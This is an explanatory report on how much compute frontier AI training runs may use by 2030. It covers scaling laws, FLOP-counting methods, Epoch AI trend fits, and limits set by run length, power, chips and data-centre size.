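# Training compute of frontier AI models in 2030, and what could replace Transformer pretraining

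## What training compute is and why forecasters track it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers write the totals in powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP means 10 to the power of 25 operations. The count covers a model's full final training run but not the smaller experiments before it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects these figures, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

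Forecasters track training compute because models tend to improve as it rises, and because it depends on things people can count years in advance, such as chip factories and power stations. In a 2024 review of the trend, Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have".

### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it uses its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published its details. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and that the average token covers about four characters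 of English.

Llama is a Transformer, a 2017 design used in most of today's language models. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers (16,384 of them in Llama 3.1 405B) and passes these lists through a stack of layers (126). In each layer, attention compares every token with all the earlier ones and mixes in information from the relevant ones, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, which is why so many proposed successors target attention.

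Training begins from random parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text and other data through the network, and after each batch the computer adjusts every parameter slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has absorbed a lot of knowledge, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the parameters using a score for each attempt. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a comparison with the known answer to a math problem, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

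Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed. Some models generate thousands of reasoning tokens before they answer, and the compute used to generate all of them counts as inference compute.

### Why loss falls predictably with compute

The standard measure of pretraining is loss, the average of a penalty based on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) for a probability of one quarter, and higher for smaller probabilities.

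A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or some other score, from compute, parameters or data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power of each of the three, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute, when allocated efficiently, was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11 per cent, and halving loss takes roughly a million times the compute. These returns are poor, but they are steady enough to be useful for forecasting. The exact shape of the network mattered little. The paper also notes that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

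They drew one conclusion that did not last. Given ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more training tokens, and developers duly built very large models on rather little text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula, among other methods:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

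N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. For a fixed amount of compute, loss is lowest when these two terms are in balance. Researchers call this choice of N and D compute-optimal, and the best N grows as compute to the power β/(α+β). The estimates of α and β are nearly equal, so N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, a model should have about ten times the parameters and train on about ten times the tokens.

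The two groups disagreed partly because Kaplan's group used the same schedule length for all its training runs. The schedule, set in advance, makes training steps large at first and small at the end, so a loss measured partway through a long schedule is worse than a shorter run could have reached with its own schedule. Many of the group's models were also very small. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 for Gopher.

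Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio is nearly constant because the two exponents are nearly equal. But it varies with the data, and Meta's fit for Llama 3 was about 41. Many developers deliberately exceed the ratio because a small model trained on extra data is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter.

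*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, advises reading scaling laws as local empirical models, since different settings give different slopes. Extrapolating beyond the fitted range has worked better in practice than that advice might suggest. Meta fitted its law to runs of at most 1e22 FLOP and extrapolated to a budget nearly four thousand times larger. The fit gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, which is why Llama has 405 billion. A second fitted curve, from loss to accuracy on a test of school science questions, only slightly underestimated the finished model's accuracy. Predicting accuracy from loss is generally less reliable, because a scaling law predicts only loss, and forecasters need other evidence to tell what a given loss means for useful work.

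### Two ways to count

The first method counts operations in the network. To process one token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out, the backward pass makes two calculations per layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one to hand the error down to the layer before, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP and brings the total to 6:

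training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, where all parameters are active, this gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8e25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports for pretraining. Inference needs only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so generating a thousand-token answer with the same model takes about 8e14 FLOP.

The rule ignores the comparisons between tokens inside attention. By the fuller formula of Kaplan and colleagues, these add about 4 per cent to the rule's estimate for Llama at the 8,000-token length that Meta used for most of pretraining, but about two-thirds at 128,000 tokens. Applying the rule to reinforcement learning also requires care, because generating the attempts takes additional forward passes.

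The second method counts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Forecasters often state the capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply it. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a run achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its database, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical of large runs. A run on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) uses about 3.5e26 FLOP.

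Llama's training compute can be estimated from hardware and training time as a check on the estimate from parameters and tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 72 days on 16,000 H100s, and Meta reports utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. At 40 per cent utilisation, that gives 4.0e25 FLOP, within about 5 per cent of the estimate from parameters and tokens.

Such agreement is possible only when a developer publishes the details. For many leading models, outsiders have to guess at the hardware or estimate the compute that would normally produce the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI excludes score-based estimates from its studies of how scores depend on compute, because including them would be circular.

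### What a FLOP count leaves out

Chips can store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 binary digits (bits). Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. An H100 does about 2e15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit speed. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 100,000-chip run above would total 7e26 FLOP over the same number of days at the same utilisation. Epoch AI does not adjust for format, so a less precise operation counts as much as a more precise one. NVIDIA also offers a mode for networks with many zeros that doubles the standard peak speed, and readers can mistake that figure for the standard one.

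Four-bit training makes the comparison even harder. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in Nvidia's 4-bit format. Its loss stayed close to that of the same model trained in 8-bit, drifting slightly above it late in training, so at that size a 4-bit operation contributed nearly as much to training as an 8-bit one. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) cautions that its own comparison of 4-bit methods may not carry over to larger production runs. The speed gain can also be small. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which used 4-bit numbers in some multiplications and longer formats elsewhere, trained only about 20 per cent faster than in 16-bit. An outsider who knows only the chips and the dates cannot tell which mixture of formats a developer used, so the compute estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

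Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to estimate training compute from parameter count. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network splits its feed-forward steps into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. For example, if a network has 1 trillion parameters in total and 50 billion active for any one token, its sparsity (the ratio of total to active parameters) is 20, and training on a token takes as much compute as in a dense model with 50 billion parameters. The formula therefore uses active parameters, as in the compute tables of *UberWeb* (2026). Using the total would overstate this network's compute twentyfold. Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts for Llama 3 to keep training stable.

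Effective compute is an attempt to measure better methods and more hardware on the same scale. It is the physical FLOP multiplied by the gain from improved algorithms, relative to a fixed older method. If a new method reaches a given loss with a third of the operations, a run of 1e26 FLOP counts as 3e26 FLOP of effective compute. Some gains come from mundane changes, such as a better tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer fits 3.94 characters of English into a token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so the same number of operations covers 24 per cent more text. Effective compute is much harder to measure than physical compute, because the multiplier depends on the old method, the scale and the test. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale, and algorithms are an obvious candidate for much of the rest.

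### From GPT-4 to 2e29

In the 2024 study that describes the Llama run, Epoch AI projected that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It likened the increase over OpenAI's GPT-4 to the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The older entries below come from a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

| Training run | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
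| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1e23 | 1/64 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5e24 | 1/8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | about 2e25 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8e25 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 H100s for 100 days (worked example) | 3.5e26 | 17 |
| Projected as feasible by 2030 | 2e29 | 10,000 |

The GPT-4 figure is uncertain because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI places it in its lowest confidence class, where the error may reach a factor of 31 in either direction. That class reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameters and data is least certain, so the compute may be better known than the class suggests. The 2030 figure is a judgement about what industry could build, and nobody has committed to spending the money. A run of that size would need about 58 million H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

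### Three separate questions

Forecasts for 2030 tend to conflate three questions: how much compute the largest training run will use, which stage of training will use most of it, and whether the model will still be a Transformer trained first to predict the next token. The amount of compute depends on chips, power, money and data. A developer with 2e29 FLOP could use nearly all of it for pretraining or most of it for reinforcement learning, and outsiders would see the same total. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, compute could stop growing while Transformers remain in use, or a new architecture could use all the compute the industry can supply.

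*Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) fits power laws similar to those for Transformers to networks that replace full attention with methods that need less compute. A smooth scaling curve therefore isn't evidence that the Transformer is indispensable.

Whether a change replaces the Transformer or only modifies it depends on how much of full attention and next-token pretraining it keeps. Mixture of experts and 4-bit arithmetic keep both, so they are modifications. So are hybrid models such as the one in Nvidia's 4-bit experiment, which combines attention with Mamba layers, a recurrent design that carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing all the tokens. A looser definition would already call this large change a replacement, but the model still uses full attention in some layers.

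An architecture that replaces the Transformer would have no full-attention layers. A training method that replaces pretraining would give a model its general knowledge without predicting the next token over a huge body of collected data, perhaps by having it restore scrambled text in any order or learn from its own actions in an environment. Reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained Transformer does not count as a replacement, even if it uses nine-tenths of the compute, because it starts from what pretraining built. An alternative that works at a few billion parameters remains a candidate until leading developers use it to train their best general-purpose models.

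## How fast training compute has grown, and what the trend implies for 2030

According to Epoch AI's dashboard as of November 2026, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, for a total increase of about 10,000 times. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. The evidence for this rate is good up to the middle of 2025. Since then, most developers of closed models (those whose parameters stay private) have published too little for outsiders to tell whether growth continued. A projection for 2030 therefore has to start from a model that is already more than a year old.

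### Fitting the trend

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against publication date, using language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. The slope gives the yearly growth factor. The fit to 42 models gave 4.8x a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. By September 2026, Epoch AI was summarising the trend as 5x a year, with an interval of 4x to 6x. A developer's newest model can fall below the line. For example, Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

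Those intervals depend on the trend being a straight line. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI also fitted lines with a break to the ten largest language models at each date. A line that bends in mid-2020 fitted clearly better than a straight one. Language models had started far behind the largest AI systems of other kinds and grew very fast until they caught up, around the time of GPT-3. After the bend, growth was 5.0x a year, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. But a line that both jumps and changes slope at the break fitted just as well, and its later slope was 6.7x a year. Over four and a half years, the gap between 5.0x and 6.7x compounds to more than a factor of three.

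The same study checked the trend against known models. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 predicts a largest training run of 1e25 FLOP in March 2023, and growth of 5x a year predicts 3e25. GPT-4 came out that month, and its estimated training compute is 2e25 FLOP. This test is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the two rates after seeing the later data. Using only models from before GPT-3, they would have picked rates between 3x and 7x a year, and predictions at those two rates differ by a factor of about 19 by the end of 2023.

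Broader samples give slightly slower growth. Training compute for the largest AI models of all kinds grew 4.2x a year after 2018, or 3.3x if the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute on simulated games. Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year since 2010, mostly from higher spending.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs for large models since 2018 to find how much each contributed to the growth in compute. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

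| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6x a year, which is less than the 4.2x that the researchers measured directly for the same period. Each factor's growth rate comes from a different set of models, because developers don't disclose the same details for every model. For models where all three factors are available, the product grows 4.3x a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10 per cent a year, but only 22 models have an estimate, and the researchers left it out. Among the five largest models, the number of chips accounts for a larger share of growth, at 48 per cent.

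Training costs and chip prices give a rough check on the total growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5x a year and that, since 2023, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2x a year.

### Estimating compute for closed models

When a developer discloses too little to count a closed model's training FLOP directly, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. It takes the median of these results over all the benchmarks available. Because newer methods get better scores from the same compute, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient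 as the Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested this by hiding the known compute of one model at a time and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 4.6e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0e24, and 2.6e25 for Llama 3.1 405B, which actually used 3.8e25.

The method works worst on recent models. Part of a reasoning model's score comes from generating more tokens at inference, so reading compute off the curve overstates the model's training compute. Better algorithms inflate the estimate too. The researchers therefore give no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and say only that each probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP.

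Estimates for other closed models are pieced together from remarks and guesses. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which suggests between 1.1e25 and 1e26 FLOP. The figure of 1.5e26 for Claude Opus 4 comes from an estimate for an older, smaller model and a judgement about how much Anthropic scaled up. The estimates don't always agree. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25, based on benchmark scores, but the note on Opus 4 describes GPT-4.5 as similar in scale to Grok 3, which the list puts at 4.6e26, about seven times higher.

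Epoch AI sorts its training compute estimates into three confidence classes. At 90 per cent confidence, estimates are within a factor of 3 in the highest class, 10 in the middle class and 31 in the lowest, "Speculative". If compute grows 5x a year, an error of 3x equals eight months of growth, and an error of 31x equals more than two years.

Projections usually start from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It based these estimates on xAI's often vague statements about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from it. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 246 million H100-hours would supply only 3.5e26 FLOP. Reaching 5e26 would require either 56 per cent utilisation, which is above the usual range for large runs, or some use of faster 8-bit arithmetic.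 An error of 1.5x in the starting point would not be surprising.

Public data on training compute is even scarcer for 2026. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts as of 12 August 2026, covering 62 systems and taking compute figures mainly from Epoch AI's database. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have a training compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems do not, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Costa selected the systems for the audit and does not claim to cover all releases, so these proportions may not hold across the industry. However, the missing estimates are all for closed commercial models, many of them likely among the largest, so a trend fitted to the remaining models could miss either a slowdown or an acceleration.

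In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Had the record kept growing at 5x a year, it would have reached about 3.3e27 FLOP by then. Hardware for a run of that size existed by November at the latest, when Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 5e27 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Developers may have trained larger models without publishing the figures, or growth may have slowed, but public data are not enough to tell which.

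### Extending the trend to 2030

The projection covers the four and a half years from July 2025 to January 2030, so it is 5e26 × g^4.5, where g is the yearly growth factor. The last column of the table is based on the pessimistic assumption that no model had exceeded Grok 4's training compute by September 2026 and that growth resumed only then.

| Growth per year | January 2030 | January 2031 | January 2030, growth resuming in September 2026 |
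|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7e28 | 2.1e29 | 1.9e28 |
| 4x | 2.6e29 | 1.0e30 | 5.1e28 |
| 5x | 7e29 | 3.5e30 | 1.1e29 |

"By 2030" can mean the start or the end of that year, a difference of one year's growth. To reach the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI judged feasible, training compute would have to grow 3.8x a year to meet a January 2030 deadline, but only 3x a year to get there by the end of December 2030. If growth resumed only in September 2026, the January deadline would require 6x a year.

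An error in the starting point changes every projection by the same proportion. If Grok 4 actually used 3.5e26 FLOP, every number in the table would be 30 per cent lower. The uncertainty in the growth rate matters much more, because the 3x and 5x rows differ tenfold by January 2030.

The 4x row deserves at least as much weight as the 5x row. Record training compute grew about 4.0x a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4, and about 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The fitted trend is steeper, probably because it covers five models at a time. GPT-3 was well ahead of its rivals in 2020, and as they caught up, they raised the fitted slope without raising the record.

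### Run length has to stop growing

Developers can in principle keep increasing compute for a long time by using more and faster chips, but they can't keep lengthening training runs because they eventually have to release the model. Epoch AI finds that training time grew by 1.4x a year (interval 1.3x to 1.5x) among 38 frontier language models published since 2020.

The economic limit comes from the cost of waiting. Suppose a developer must release a model at time T and commits to its chips and algorithms when training starts, at time s. Starting later leaves less time to train but allows better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to (T − s) × e^(gs), which is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35x:

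longest worthwhile run = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

This matches the study's central estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms will improve. The formula gives 12 months if they improve 2x a year, and less than six months if they improve 6x a year. Faster progress makes a long run less worthwhile because the developer's methods become outdated earlier in the run.

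On the current trend, training runs will reach the limit on their length in about May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation ignores rising budgets, on the grounds that a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. Including rising budgets gives a limit of less than six months.

Epoch AI also tried a simpler limit, capping training runs at one year. For 19 models with estimates of both compute and duration, it calculated how much compute the same hardware would have supplied over a full year. That figure grew 3.2x a year, while actual training compute grew 4.8x. If both trends continue, actual compute would reach the one-year figure in March 2029 (90 per cent interval February 2028 to November 2030). A three-year cap would move the date to 2031, but competition makes such long runs unlikely.

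The 2030 projection depends on how fast compute grows once training runs stop getting longer. Dividing the 5x annual growth by the 1.4x that comes from longer runs leaves 3.6x. The one-year line gives 3.2x, and the older trends for chip numbers and chip speed multiply to only 2.4x. If growth from Grok 4 continues at 5x until May 2027 and then drops to one of these rates, the largest run of January 2030 would be 2.8e29, 2.1e29 or 1.0e29 FLOP, respectively, instead of 7e29. If runs stop getting longer in March 2029 instead, the effect is much smaller because only ten months remain. With 3.2x growth from then on, the projection is still about 5e29.

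Developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. But the computing power behind frontier runs was already growing about 2.4x a year, while the world's stock of Nvidia computing power grew 2.3x. To grow much faster, the largest runs would have to use an ever larger share of the world's chips. I therefore consider 1e29 to 3e29 FLOP a more defensible reading of the trend for January 2030 than 7e29, before considering whether enough power and money will be available.

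### Forecasts of model counts

Some researchers have projected how many models will exceed given training compute thresholds, because the European Union and the United States have written such thresholds into their rules. These projections require an assumption about how much compute the largest training run will use, so they also serve as forecasts of that amount.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from all the compute used for AI. They have it grow about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of a 3.4x forecast and the 6.3x growth they measured in total training compute. They assign 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent after that. The largest model of each year takes between roughly 5 and 50 per cent of the training total, and the rest goes to smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Running the model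 a thousand times with different inputs gives these totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Median number of models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 1e26 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 1e27 | 27 | 9 to 56 |
| 1e28 | 3 | 0 to 8 |
| 1e29 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

When applied to 2020 to 2023, the same method gave intervals that contained every observed count. Its forecast for the largest run is lower than the 5x-a-year trend implies. Starting from Grok 4, that trend would bring the largest run to 1.4e29 FLOP by the end of 2028, above a threshold that no model passes even in the 95th-percentile forecast. Growth of 3x a year would bring it to 2.3e28 FLOP, well within the range in the table.

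Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the compute of the largest training run from spending on the cluster, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then assumes that other models are distributed below that maximum as they have been since 2010. In the median scenario, compute grows 4.6x a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. About 30 models exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and 235 do by 2030. Kumar and Manning expect a similar number, 24, by the start of 2027, but both projections use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

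In the median scenario, the first models above 1e28 FLOP appear in 2028. Two more years of 4.6x annual growth would bring the largest run to roughly 2e29 FLOP. Longer training runs contribute little to this growth. They start at 100 days, a figure based on models such as GPT-4 and Grok 3, and lengthen by only about 13 per cent a year at first. Epoch AI originally assumed a $300 billion cluster but cut it after finding that all the projected models together would need too much power.

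Two other scenarios show how much the projection depends on investment. If progress disappoints and the largest cluster costs only $30 billion in 2030, 61 models exceed 1e26 FLOP by then. If the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and many more developers are near the frontier, 528 models exceed it. The researchers' uncertainty about spending in 2030 spans a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for chip efficiency and run length.

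RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether a developer will publish a model trained with at least 1e27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. If the largest training run's compute had grown 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it would have passed that threshold around December 2025. At 3x a year, it would have done so around February 2026, so the trend strongly suggests that a developer will publish such a model by the deadline.

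The answer also depends on what developers disclose. The platform relies first on developers' statements, then on Epoch AI's estimates, even those rated speculative. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, the organisers will consult other experts. A developer could therefore train a model with well over 1e27 FLOP and leave the question unresolved for months if it published nothing that outsiders could use to estimate the total.

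## How large a training run chips, power and networks could support

If growth in training compute slows somewhat, the largest run in January 2030 would use 1e29 to 3e29 FLOP. A run of that size would need gigawatts of electricity, millions of advanced chips and a network fast enough to keep them all training the same model. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of these inputs would allow by 2030. The study also covers training data, which could set a separate limit.

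| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power on one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips available to one run | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | at least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer and batch | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The ranges are 80 per cent confidence intervals for runs of two to nine months. Power is the tightest constraint, followed by chips. The study combined these limits to reach its figure of 2e29 FLOP.

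### Why 2e29 FLOP needs about 6 gigawatts

A gigawatt (GW) is enough for roughly a million US homes. Epoch AI calculated the power for a 2e29 run from that of Llama 3.1 405B. Each of Llama's 16,000 H100s needed 1,700 watts: 700 for the chip and the rest for servers, networking and cooling. The whole cluster therefore needed 27 megawatts (MW). A 2e29 run is about 5,000 times larger, but it needs much less than 5,000 times the power, for three reasons:

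- Chips do 1.28 times as many operations per watt each year, or about 4 times as many by 2030.
- Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic doubles the operations per watt.
- A run three times as long, about seven months, needs a third of the power.

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

The power needed depends heavily on the length of the run. Finishing in 100 days would take about 12 GW. Four-bit training would reduce this, but the researchers conservatively assumed it would not be practical. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US electricity industry research institute, estimated that the largest run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

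Today's hardware would need far more than 6 GW to reach the same compute. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that a 10 GW cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips would perform 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days. That is a quarter of the compute of the 6 GW run, despite two-thirds more power, because the run is less than half as long, the chips are less efficient than those expected in 2030, and utilisation is 30 per cent instead of about 40. The 6 GW figure therefore holds only if chips keep improving and the developer is willing to train for seven months.

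### Finding the power

A single 5 GW campus could support a training run of about 7e28 in 100 days, but would need more than 300 days to reach 2e29. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, so in practice the campus could support a little under 2e29. Epoch AI considered more than 10 GW in one place unlikely, because all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, might together have about that much by 2030.

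Linking sites gives a developer access to more of the national supply. The study projects that US data centre capacity will grow 15 per cent a year, from about 40 GW in 2024 to 90 GW in 2030. Non-AI computing, growing 8 per cent a year, would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company has a third of the AI capacity and devotes 80 per cent of its share to one run, that run would get about 8 GW.

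This estimate is the difference between two large numbers, so a small change in either can change it a lot. If total capacity grew 20 per cent a year instead of 15, the amount left for AI would double to about 60 GW. This helps explain why the range for linked sites is so wide, from 2 to 45 GW.

Delays in grid connections and equipment also limit how quickly new power becomes available. In 2024, new US power projects typically waited five years for a grid connection, transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and electrical transformers took up to two years to arrive. By late 2025, according to Epoch AI, large customers' requests to connect more than 200 MW took over 55 months. Some developers generate their own power in the meantime, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than 1 GW off the grid.

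Power grids have spare capacity, but it is scattered. Grids are built for peak demand, and many gas plants sit idle for most of the year. Norris and colleagues (2025), whom Epoch AI cites, estimated that the US grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres willing to cut their use for 22 hours a year. The most spare capacity Epoch AI found at any one gas plant was about 800 MW. A developer could therefore find 10 GW much more easily at twenty sites than at one.

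### Chips and memory

A 2e29 FLOP training run would need 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents running for six months in 8-bit arithmetic. Since several companies compete for chips, the world would have to produce about 100 million in total for one company to get that many. Epoch AI's central estimate was that 100 million would be available for a single run, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

In 2024, two manufacturing steps limited the production of AI chips: making high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Capacity to make the processors themselves was less of a problem, because the 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5 per cent of the relevant production line at TSMC, Nvidia's main manufacturer.

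The study assumed that output of AI processors would grow 30 to 100 per cent a year and that each new chip would be 44 per cent faster than the previous year's. At those rates, the total computing power of the chips made each year would grow 1.9x to 2.9x annually. According to Epoch AI, it has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, which is within that range.

The stock of chips is also growing fast enough. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide across Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. If the stock grew 2.5x a year, it would reach about 610 million by the end of 2029. The study assumed the largest run could use about 26 per cent of the stock, so its central estimate of 100 million for that run would require a stock of roughly 385 million.

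Memory could slow this growth. If chips get 44 per cent faster each year, their number must grow 74 per cent a year to sustain 2.5x annual growth in computing power. According to forecasts that Epoch AI cited in 2024, the supply of high-bandwidth memory would grow only 45 to 60 per cent a year, and manufacturers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. If the number of chips grew only as fast as the memory supply in those forecasts, the world would have 300 to 440 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. That would still be enough for a 2e29 FLOP run, so a memory shortage alone probably would not prevent one.

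### What companies have built since 2024

The size of the largest data centre has grown much faster than the total stock of chips. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. The last column below shows how much training compute each site could supply in 120 days at 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 120 days |
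|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | September 2024 | 100,000 | 3.6e26 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | June 2025 | 300,000 | 1.1e27 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 760,000 | 2.8e27 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | November 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.4e27 |
| Goodnight (Google) | October 2027, planned | 2.0 million | 7.3e27 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028, planned | 3.7 million | 1.3e28 |

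For Colossus 2, the calculation is:

1.5 million × 1e15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 10.4 million seconds ≈ 5.4e27 FLOP

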